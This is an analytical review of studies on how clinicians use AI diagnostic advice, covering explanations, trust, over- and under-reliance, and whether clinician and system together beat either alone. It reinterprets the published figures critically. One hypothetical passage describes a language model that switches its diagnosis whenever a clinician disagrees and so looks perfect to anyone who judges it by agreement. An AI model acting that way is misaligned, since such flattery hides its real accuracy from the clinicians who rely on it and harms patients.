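*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone. The other three groups each saw a different type of GPT-4 output: a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

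Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2). Those who saw standard answers or lists were not significantly more accurate than the control group. The researchers conclude that seeing the steps helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was correct.

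Their data on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Standard answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

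When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning repeated its diagnosis about as often as those who saw the standard answer. The steps therefore helped them resist errors only in comparison with the list. There is also no sign that they checked the steps closely, since they agreed with right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong than when it was right. By the test at the start of this section, the steps did no visible harm when GPT-4 was wrong, but it is uncertain whether they helped when it was right.

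That benefit is hard to measure because asking GPT-4 for steps also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases with the steps, 75% with the standard answer and 65% for the first item on the list. Better diagnoses alone could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right and still found an advantage for the steps. They also analyzed only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the steps had no significant advantage. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases in which the format made the most difference.

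The standard answer was also more than a bare prediction, averaging 63 words and sometimes including reasons. The figures for wrong advice come from four cases for the steps, five for the standard answer and seven for the list, so a few unusually convincing errors could have changed them considerably.

The list of differential diagnoses did worst, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling too early on one answer. In the paper's example, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step answer gave this diagnosis, citing the long blindness as a sign of an old disease in the eye. The list began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so a radiologist is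 less likely to think of a sixth.

A smaller experiment found no effect of format on accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung lesions with a conversational AI system that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors chose between three diagnoses and were right 95.5% to 97.3% of the time, depending on the format. With 220 answers per format, the best and worst differed by about four correct answers. Doctors trusted some formats more than others, but the task was too easy to show whether any format improved their judgement. They also always had an explanation, so the study can't show whether having one mattered.

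The doctors took longer when the system made more errors. With decision trees, the average time per case rose from 79 to 107 seconds, while with tables it rose from 85 to 91. The extra time may have gone into checking, as Chu and colleagues suggest, but it had no measurable effect on the difference in accuracy between formats.

### Marks on the scan

Explanations that mark the abnormality itself should do better if Fok and Weld are right. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised crossover trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that used such marks. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices, including trainees and doctors from other specialties, examined 50 head CT scans for bleeding. They worked without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. The predictions were right in 80% of cases.

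When the advice was right, marked scans multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is normally right 80% of the time would then be right about 88% of the time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marks, because a right prediction helps even without them. It also leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong, so it covers only half of the test.

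The trial also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, states this finding in its title. The finding depends on how often the system is right. If the system were right in 80% of cases, and clinicians rejected 10% of its right predictions and followed 30% of its wrong ones, under-reliance would cause errors in 8% of all cases and over-reliance in 6%, even though clinicians would be three times as likely to mishandle a given wrong prediction as a given right one.

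*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compares AI predictions alone with predictions plus explanations. The average of sensitivity and specificity for 76 dermatologists was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance alone (P = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the gain could come from better judgement or just from following a good system more often.

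*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, also found differences between clinicians. Ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions without explanations reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The sonographers varied in how much they relied on the system and how well they performed, so an average gain from explanations doesn't mean that a particular clinician will benefit.

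### Why the results differ

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between lay people and physicians to how each group uses an explanation. Physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the explanation with what they know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. The medical students' greater reliance fits this account. So does a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. The researchers suggest that doctors who don't specialise in reading X-rays, such as emergency physicians, may benefit most from AI advice, but they also warn about blind over-reliance on it.

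However, expertise can't fully protect clinicians from AI errors. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were qualified, but their accuracy still fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used biased models. Experienced radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 80% of assessments where the reasons in its list were also wrong. The physicians in the skin study seem more resistant than either group, but their low unaided accuracy probably explains part of the difference.

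An experiment can detect less when its task is very easy or very hard. Chu's doctors were already too accurate for any format to help them much, while Xu's physicians were wrong so often that bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Accuracy could rise or fall among Jabbour's clinicians (73% unaided), Khanna's students (62%) and Xu's lay people (70%). All three groups became less accurate when they received misleading advice from the system, and explanations either increased the loss or failed to prevent it.

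The verifiability argument explains these failures fairly well. A lay person can't verify what an irregular mole means, a student can't verify a treatment priority, and a clinician can't verify pneumonia from a coloured collarbone. A clinical success that confirms the argument is harder to find. Marks on a brain scan are the best candidate, because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge whether it is blood. But the reported comparison doesn't show that the marks helped readers reject wrong predictions. None of these clinical experiments changed only how easily clinicians could check the answer.

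Whether a doctor can check an explanation also depends on their expertise. When an AI marks a bright spot on a scan as blood, a radiologist may recognise at once that it is calcium, while a trainee may take the mark as confirmation. An explanation that helps specialists catch a wrong diagnosis could therefore fail to help a less experienced doctor on the night shift, who needs it more.

### Wrong advice and actual disagreement

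Wrong advice sometimes matches the clinician's own diagnosis. In the earlier example with independent errors, the clinician makes the same mistake in a fifth of the cases that the system gets wrong. A clinician who appears to follow the system in those cases has only kept their own diagnosis. Most correct advice also matches what the clinician already thought.

To identify a disagreement, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. Khanna and colleagues recorded this for every decision. Xu and colleagues recorded it for the half of their participants who answered before seeing the advice. Chu and colleagues gave doctors up to 90 seconds with each case before showing the advice but did not collect an answer then. Spitzer and colleagues measured only whether the final diagnosis matched GPT-4's, so some of the 80% agreement with its wrong first choices may come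 from radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. Jabbour's experiment compared accuracy with and without advice. The brain-scan trial included readings without AI, but it counted any final decision against correct advice as under-reliance, regardless of what the reader had first thought.

Even the studies that recorded a first answer report their main results by whether the advice was right rather than whether it contradicted the person. We can roughly estimate the effect of explanations on disagreements for Khanna's students by assuming they were right 61.7% of the time on their own, whether or not GPT-4o was right. Explanations would then have led them to accept right advice in an extra 16% of the cases where it contradicted their wrong answer (6.3/38.3), and to give up a right answer in an extra 8% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it (4.9/61.7). Overall, the share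 of these disagreements that the students settled correctly would rise by about 7 percentage points.

The students probably also found the questions that GPT-4o got wrong harder than the rest. If they were right on only 40% of those questions, explanations would have led them to give up the right answer in about 12% of the disagreements in which they had it.

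## What does disagreement do to clinicians' trust?

Most of the experiments described so far measured reliance by comparing the diagnoses that clinicians made with and without a system's advice or explanation. Trust, the attitude behind reliance, could change with every disagreement. The clinician who expected pneumonia may take the system more seriously next time if the CT scan shows that the breathless patient had an embolism, or stop reading its output if the scan shows no clot.

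### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. The Trust in Automation Scale has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, then average all 12. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) used this scale with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics who had tried a system that estimates a patient's risk from their records and shows the findings behind the estimate. The clinicians' average score was 5.18.

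The right score on this scale depends on how accurate the system is. A score of 5.18 would be too high for a system that is usually wrong and perhaps too low for one that is almost always right. People can also give a score without having seen the system perform. The HIV clinicians in the study by Wu and colleagues gave the statement "This system is trustworthy" an average of 3.88 out of 5, and "I will use it again" 4.06. But the researchers had filled in the mock-up's risk levels themselves and told the clinicians that these were not real predictions. The ratings must therefore reflect the design of the screens and what the clinicians already thought of AI.

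Interviews can show what people trust a system to do and under what conditions, which an average trust score would hide. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a system that estimates which of four conditions a new patient needs treatment for. The psychologists first worked out what the output meant, then considered what could go wrong, and then decided when they would rely on the system. For instance, they would use it to screen patients before an interview, as long as it flagged any risk of suicide.

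A rise in trust is not a benefit in itself. Kelly and colleagues cite an earlier review arguing that trust should be appropriate, not as high as possible. In the earlier example, the clinician was right in 80% of cases and the system in 85%, so the system was right in 59% of their disagreements. A clinician who trusted that system more and followed it more often would become slightly more accurate. If the system were right in only 70% of cases, it would be right in 37% of disagreements, and the same rise in trust would make the clinician less accurate.

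Confidence can also rise without a clear gain in accuracy. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, clinicians rated their confidence in their own assessments at 3.71 out of 5 with the system's help and 3.29 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, for whom it rose from 62.5% to 72.5%. That is probably four more correct answers out of 40, which could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish whether the extra confidence was justified.

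### Trust and decisions in medical imaging

Ud Din and colleagues counted how often explanations of imaging systems had a positive effect on different outcomes. For each outcome, the table includes only studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
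| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust rose in 73% of the studies that measured it, and decisions improved in 68%. These figures are too close to show that explanations affect trust more than decisions. According to the review's lists, 24 studies measured both outcomes, but the totals don't show whether trust and accuracy rose in the same studies, so they can't show that better decisions accompany higher trust.

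The count for decisions also exaggerates what explanations contribute, because some studies compared an AI prediction plus an explanation with no AI. In one study counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the gain, and the further 0.8 points from the heat map were not statistically significant.

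The count for trust relies on clinicians' self-reports, which can be misleading. When researchers tested 27 eye specialists on six types of explanation, the specialists often understood less than they thought. The count also gives good and bad studies equal weight. Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight to have a low risk of bias.

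The last row of the table is the most relevant to disagreement and has the least evidence. Both studies with a positive result used displays designed to make clinicians compare alternatives. In a separate study, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate model's predictions and heat maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. A survey of the physicians' trust alone would not have shown this.

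### What clinicians do with the system's reasons

One clinician in the HIV study would open an explanation only when they disagreed with the system. This would save time, but when the clinician was wrong and the system's estimate matched their mistake, they would never examine the reasons for it. Another clinician wanted to use the system alongside their normal practice for a while before trusting it, which would at least give them a record of when it agreed with them and when it didn't.

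Clinicians told Zhu and colleagues how they responded to the system's reasons. One kidney specialist normally focused on albumin and potassium, but the system gave more weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and would lead her to check the literature. In another case, the system's written summary mentioned digestive disease although the patient's record had a value of zero for it. A chief physician said doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

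The researchers conclude that clinicians learn from a disagreement only if the system's reasons are clinically plausible, and that illogical reasons cause an immediate, catastrophic loss of trust. Both conclusions go beyond the evidence. Nobody tested whether the kidney specialist learned anything, and the trust scores don't measure how much trust any clinician lost after a particular error. The interviews show which reasons clinicians are inclined to accept or reject.

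Plausibility is also an imperfect guide to whether the system is right. A clinician can check a claim about digestive disease against the record, and if it is false, the system has a fault that may affect other patients. The record can't show whether an unexpected feature weight is right. Another chief physician distrusted the system because it emphasised cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, which she thought contradicted conventional knowledge. She may have been right, but a radiologist could have raised the same objection to the network that found unrecognised signs of pain in knee X-rays. Clinicians who reject every implausible reason will reject some discoveries and still accept wrong diagnoses that come with plausible reasons.

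The intensive-care staff Rahman and colleagues interviewed were more tolerant, and mostly accepted the conflicting explanations described earlier. They also mostly accepted a second pair of explanations, for another patient's alert, in which both methods listed the vital sign behind the alarm but ranked it differently. Six of the 14 doctors and nurses said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said of such an alert that she "would probably always take that seriously", even if the explanation was poor, because staff would examine the patient anyway.

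This tolerance makes sense for an alert that only prompts staff to check on the patient. If the patient is deteriorating, they can find the cause at the bedside. A kidney specialist judging a patient's risk over the next year has no such quick check, so the reasons matter more. Both alerts were also correct, so the interviews are little evidence of how staff would react to conflicting explanations of a wrong alert.

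### When disagreement looks like error

Twelve of the 14 intensive-care clinicians said they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking. If no later test reveals the correct diagnosis, agreement may be their only evidence of whether the system is right, but it can mislead them badly.

In the earlier example with independent errors, the clinician and the system agree in 71% of cases. A clinician who treated every disagreement as the system's mistake would therefore estimate its accuracy at 71%, when it is actually 85%, higher than their own. Disagreement would lower their trust even though the system was usually right when the two disagreed.

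The same reasoning would lead clinicians to trust a system that copies them. A language model that changed its diagnosis whenever a clinician disagreed would end up agreeing in every case, and would look perfect to anyone who judged it by agreement. To avoid this mistake, clinicians need to learn their patients' final diagnoses and compare them with both their own first opinions and the model's.

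### Physicians who kept to a wrong classification

However, learning the outcomes may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover from patients' recoveries that an AI was wrong. In these experiments, the AI classified patients with an invented disease as having high or low sensitivity to an invented drug, rather than diagnosing them. The drug actually had the same effect on both groups.

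The first experiment had 105 physicians and the second 118. Each physician saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label, and knew only the patients' labels and that they all had the disease. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

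| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Share given the drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Share given the drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and rated it about 20 points more effective for those patients. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug did nothing.

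In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the classification look correct. They treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To detect the error, a physician had to compare recoveries among only the treated patients in the two groups, rather than among all patients. A hospital could create the same illusion if its doctors investigated only the patients a system labelled high-risk, and so found more disease among them.

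This can't explain the second experiment, in which both groups recovered at the same rate whatever the physicians did. The physicians did have few untreated cases to learn from, since they withheld the drug from only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients on average. Some may also have rated how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug helped, since the average ratings for "high sensitivity" patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. But this misunderstanding would affect both groups equally, and the ratings still differed by label.

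It is less clear that the physicians were trusting AI in particular, because no group saw the same labels from another source, such as a laboratory test. Earlier experiments with members of the public had similar results, even though the researchers had not described the classification as AI-based. People may find it hard to unlearn any label that guides what they do.

The questionnaires did not predict which physicians would follow the labels. After treating all 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. The difference in how they treated the two groups of patients was not significantly larger among those who gave higher ratings or had a more positive attitude to AI in general. A hospital could not have used these ratings to identify the physicians most likely to over-rely on the system.

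Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to real care. The physicians could not check the label against patient histories or medical knowledge, and nobody told them that the AI might be unreliable. They also had no diagnosis of their own, so the AI conflicted with the outcomes rather than with the physician's prior judgement.

### The same result with two labels

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) recorded physicians' own judgements and found that they relied too little on AI. The experiment recruited 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Danish clinics. They read written cases of suspected urinary tract infection, judged how likely a bacterial infection was and decided on treatment. They then received a test result and reconsidered both. Some read that the result came from a urine dipstick, a familiar paper test, and others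 read that it came from an AI tool using patient data, with the same stated accuracy.

The physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI. About a third largely ignored the AI's result. This group worked in clinics that used less technology, but was similar to their colleagues in prescribing and other measures of clinical practice.

Physicians who used the AI result also misjudged how much a negative one should count. The paper cites a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58% for the part of the dipstick test that the experiment varied, meaning it is positive in 81% of infected patients and negative in 58% of uninfected ones. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 81/42, or 1.9, in favour of infection, and a negative result has a ratio of 58/19, or 3.1, against it. If a physician initially puts the probability of infection at 50%, a positive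 result should raise it to 66% and a negative one should lower it to 25%.

The physicians took account of this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded about correctly to the AI's positive results but treated its negative results as no more informative. In the example, their estimate would have fallen only to 34% instead of 25%. As a result, they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

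Physicians could also give a result too much weight. In some cases, they saw a dipstick result together with an AI result that already took the dipstick into account. Although they knew about the overlap, they changed their estimates almost as much as if the two results had been independent. A clinician can therefore distrust AI in general and still count the same evidence twice. This could happen with the breathless patient if a clinician raised an embolism estimate because of the swollen calf when the estimate already accounted for it.

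Some of the physicians' caution about AI may have been reasonable. They had used dipsticks for years, whereas the AI tool was hypothetical and they had only the researchers' word for its accuracy. They may also have assumed that it used symptoms they had already considered, in which case they would have been right to change their estimates less. This discussion paper has not been peer reviewed.

The Danish physicians discounted a correct AI result, while the physicians in the drug experiments kept relying on a wrong one. One possible reason is that the Danish physicians had symptoms to consider and opinions of their own, whereas the others had only the label and the recoveries. If so, the same doctor might rely too little on AI for a familiar illness and too much for a rare one. The two studies differ in too many other ways for us to test this by comparing them.

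### After a visible error

A clinician who sees the system make a mistake should trust it less, but how much less depends on what they already know about it. Suppose they have seen it give the right diagnosis in 17 of 20 cases, or 85%. Another error lowers this to 17 of 21, or 81%, and six correct diagnoses in a row would restore it. If they had seen the same accuracy over 200 cases, another error would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

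On this view, one ordinary mistake should not destroy trust in a system with a good record. A larger loss of trust is justified if the mistake reveals a fault likely to recur. The digestive disease that was not in the patient's record may have been such a mistake. Explanations can reveal these faults, so they may lower trust for good reason even when the diagnosis is right.

The intensive-care clinicians expected trust to grow with repeated use and accurate predictions. They also thought that too many false alarms would lead staff to lose trust and ignore the alerts. These views are plausible, but they aren't based on experience with AI decision-support tools. Eleven of the 14 clinicians had used only tools without AI, and the other three had never used a computer-based one.

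None of these studies measured clinicians' trust before an error, after it and again later, so they can't show whether trust recovers or how long recovery takes. Most observed each clinician for a single session. The drug experiments gave physicians feedback on 60 patients, but they did so in one sitting and didn't measure trust along the way. Ud Din and colleagues found that none of the 51 studies they reviewed followed clinicians over time.

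In the US embolism data, the longest record described so far, radiologists rejected fewer of the system's positive findings in the second year than in the first. These yearly figures measure reliance, not trust, and don't show what a radiologist did after discovering a particular mistake.

Rahman and colleagues conclude from their interviews that explanations matter most when a system is new and less once clinicians trust it. If so, clinicians would be least likely to read explanations after a long run of good results. A system that then began to make errors, for example because the hospital had bought a new scanner, might go unchecked for some time.

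## Do clinician and system together diagnose better than either alone?

Clinicians and systems make partly different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. Researchers call it complementarity when the two together are more accurate than either alone. If the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the system in 85%, complementarity means that together they are right in more than 85%.

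A study of complementarity needs to measure accuracy on the same cases for clinicians alone, the system alone, and both together. Many studies leave out the system's accuracy on its own. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends this, arguing that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI do better than physicians without it. But that standard is low, because clinicians would meet it by copying a system more accurate than they are.

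Reviewers disagree about how often clinicians and AI together outperform either alone. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* describes growing evidence that they can. But *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health-care studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

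### Physicians working with a language model

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues, physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores. The median score was 74% for physicians using conventional resources and 92% for the model alone, so the physicians who had the model failed to benefit from much of its diagnostic ability.

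Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether a better way of working together would help. They gave 70 US physicians up to six of the same cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's, and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. One group could use the model from the start, while the other answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, and then saw the model's answer.

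| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians, after seeing the model's second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who used the model from the start | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The scores cover the reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the final diagnosis. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the model alone. The physicians improved but did not score higher than the model on either figure. The model's lead was not statistically significant, but its score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

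The 75% is the average for the first answers of physicians who then saw the model's opinion, rather than for a separate control group, so some of their 7-point gain may come from having a second look at the case. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for succeeding where the 2024 trial had not, but greater experience with AI could explain part of the improvement. In the 2024 trial, 32% of the physicians had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in the new one. Nobody in the new trial used the ordinary model, so the two designs weren't compared directly.

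The model's second opinion helped physicians far more often than it hurt them. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Some of the unchanged cases already had full marks, and in others the physician may have rejected good advice, but the totals don't show how many of each there were.

Radiologists can also fail to benefit from a good system. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy. They gave the output less weight than it deserved. Seeing it helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident, and did harm when the model was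 uncertain.

### How selective a clinician's veto has to be

When the system is more accurate than the clinician, it is right in most of their disagreements. A clinician who overrules it at random will therefore do more harm than good. Compared with always following the system, overruling raises accuracy only if

(chance of overruling wrong advice) ÷ (chance of overruling right advice) > (disagreements in which the system is right) ÷ (disagreements in which the clinician is right)

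The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of a veto. If the clinician is right 80% of the time, the system is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, this ratio must exceed 17/12, or about 1.4. If the system's accuracy rises to 95%, the ratio must exceed 4.75, and at 99% it must exceed about 25.

A study of Barrett's oesophagus gives enough detail to calculate the ratio. In this condition, the lining of the lower gullet changes and can become cancerous, and endoscopists look for early signs of cancer with a camera. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists assess videos with and without a system that marks suspicious areas. Of the 96 videos, 51 showed cancer or abnormal tissue that can precede it. The published counts can be regrouped by who was right before the endoscopist saw the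 system's output:

| Right before the endoscopist saw the output | Decisions | Right with the system's help | Wrong with the system's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 640 | 629 | 11 |
| Only the system | 240 | 86 | 154 |
| Only the endoscopist | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Neither | 84 | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists were right in 69% of decisions alone and 74% with the system's help, while the system alone was right in 85%. If the endoscopists had settled every disagreement with the system correctly, they would have been right in 92%. They settled only 136 of the 310 disagreements correctly (44%), slightly below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

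When endoscopists disagreed with the system, they overruled it in 71% of the cases where it was wrong (50 of 70) and 64% of the cases where it was right (154 of 240). They were therefore only 1.1 times as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice. Because the system was right 3.4 times as often as it was wrong in these disagreements (240/70), that likelihood ratio needed to exceed 3.4 for overruling to improve on the system. In interviews, endoscopists often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the system and said its output "did not feel right", a feeling that, on these figures, was almost no evidence of an error.

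When the system was right and the endoscopist had been wrong, the endoscopist stayed wrong 64% of the time. The paper's abstract makes this problem look smaller by reporting that endoscopists disregarded correct advice in 16% of cases. That is a share of all 1,034 decisions, most of which involved no disagreement. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 (about 4%) became wrong. The abstract gives this figure as 9%, but 9% is 11 of the 122 decisions that changed.

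Always following the system would have corrected 165 of the endoscopists' decisions and made 55 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" in the system would have made about 16% more cases right, but that figure leaves out the 55 decisions that would have become wrong.

When only the system was right, experts changed to its answer less often than non-experts did (28% of cases versus 38%). With the system's help, non-experts reached 75% accuracy and experts 74%. The comparison between the groups is uncertain because the paper describes four experts and 18 non-experts, but its counts are consistent with six experts and 16 non-experts.

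The system's on-screen mark had stayed in place continuously for more than three seconds in 82% of the endoscopists' changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5% of their changes from right to wrong. Endoscopists might do better by giving less weight to a mark that flickers, though nobody in the study tested this.

The ratio needed in an ordinary clinic could be quite different, because cancer and its precursors were far more common in these videos than among patients with Barrett's oesophagus in general, and the endoscopists could not move the camera for a better view.

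### Mammograms that only the system flagged

Breast screening produces a record of disagreements in routine care. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Flagged mammograms went to a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer. The last column is the product of the two.

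| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that a mammogram flagged by one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as one flagged only by the AI. But a woman recalled after an AI-only flag was more than six times as likely to have cancer as one recalled after a flag by one radiologist. The researchers call the lower recall rate for AI flags their most important finding.

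The 22% covers only the few women the radiologists chose to recall, presumably those whose mammograms looked most suspicious. The women they didn't recall may have had far fewer cancers, so the figure doesn't show that the radiologists missed many cancers by distrusting the AI. Finding out requires counting interval cancers, which are discovered between screenings. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers planned to do this after the follow-up period.

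*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a study of 15,356 screening examinations, suggests that less than 22% of extra recalls would find cancer. The software added 861 mammograms to the consensus discussion. Radiologists recalled 149 (17%) of these, and ten (7%) of the extra recalls found cancer. That is about 12 cancers per 1,000 mammograms flagged only by the AI, hardly more than the 10 in Sweden, although the recall rate was almost four times as high. The software and the women differed between the studies, and ten cancers are few, so this is only a hint that the Swedish radiologists were dismissing the right mammograms.

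The radiologists may have paid too little attention when the AI flagged nothing. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the discussion led to a recall more than half the time, but only 2.5% of the recalled women had cancer, so most of these recalls led to unnecessary tests. When the AI also flagged the mammogram, 34.2% of the recalled women had cancer.

The third-reader study also shows readers complementing each other. The two radiologists found 105 cancers and the software found 102, but all three together found 115. One radiologist with the software found 111, more than the two radiologists did. False alarms also increased, and the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 15.2% to 13.7%. The 115 include only cancers that at least one reader detected, so the study can't show how many all three missed.

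A clinician and a system together can more easily outperform either alone in screening, because a case flagged by either one gets another look. But at the bedside, the clinician often has to choose one diagnosis and start treatment.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its system uses the language model GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician writes it. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

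In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, about half of the clinicians received these alerts. For the rest, the system ran but hid its output, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the 39,849 visits. Clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%), with errors in roughly 29% of visits, compared with 34.5% for clinicians without alerts.

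At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert about the history, tests, diagnosis or treatment, whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. Penda then made the system faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in diagnostic errors was 6% in the first month, which could easily be chance, and 16% afterwards.

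Pressure to clear alerts could also make clinicians follow wrong ones. The fall in errors suggests that the benefits outweighed this, but the measure is rough, because two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained a diagnostic error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employs several of its authors. The study also had no group in which the system decided alone, so it can't show whether clinicians and the system together diagnose better than either alone.

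Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of almost the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, with 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish a benefit, and it makes a large one unlikely.

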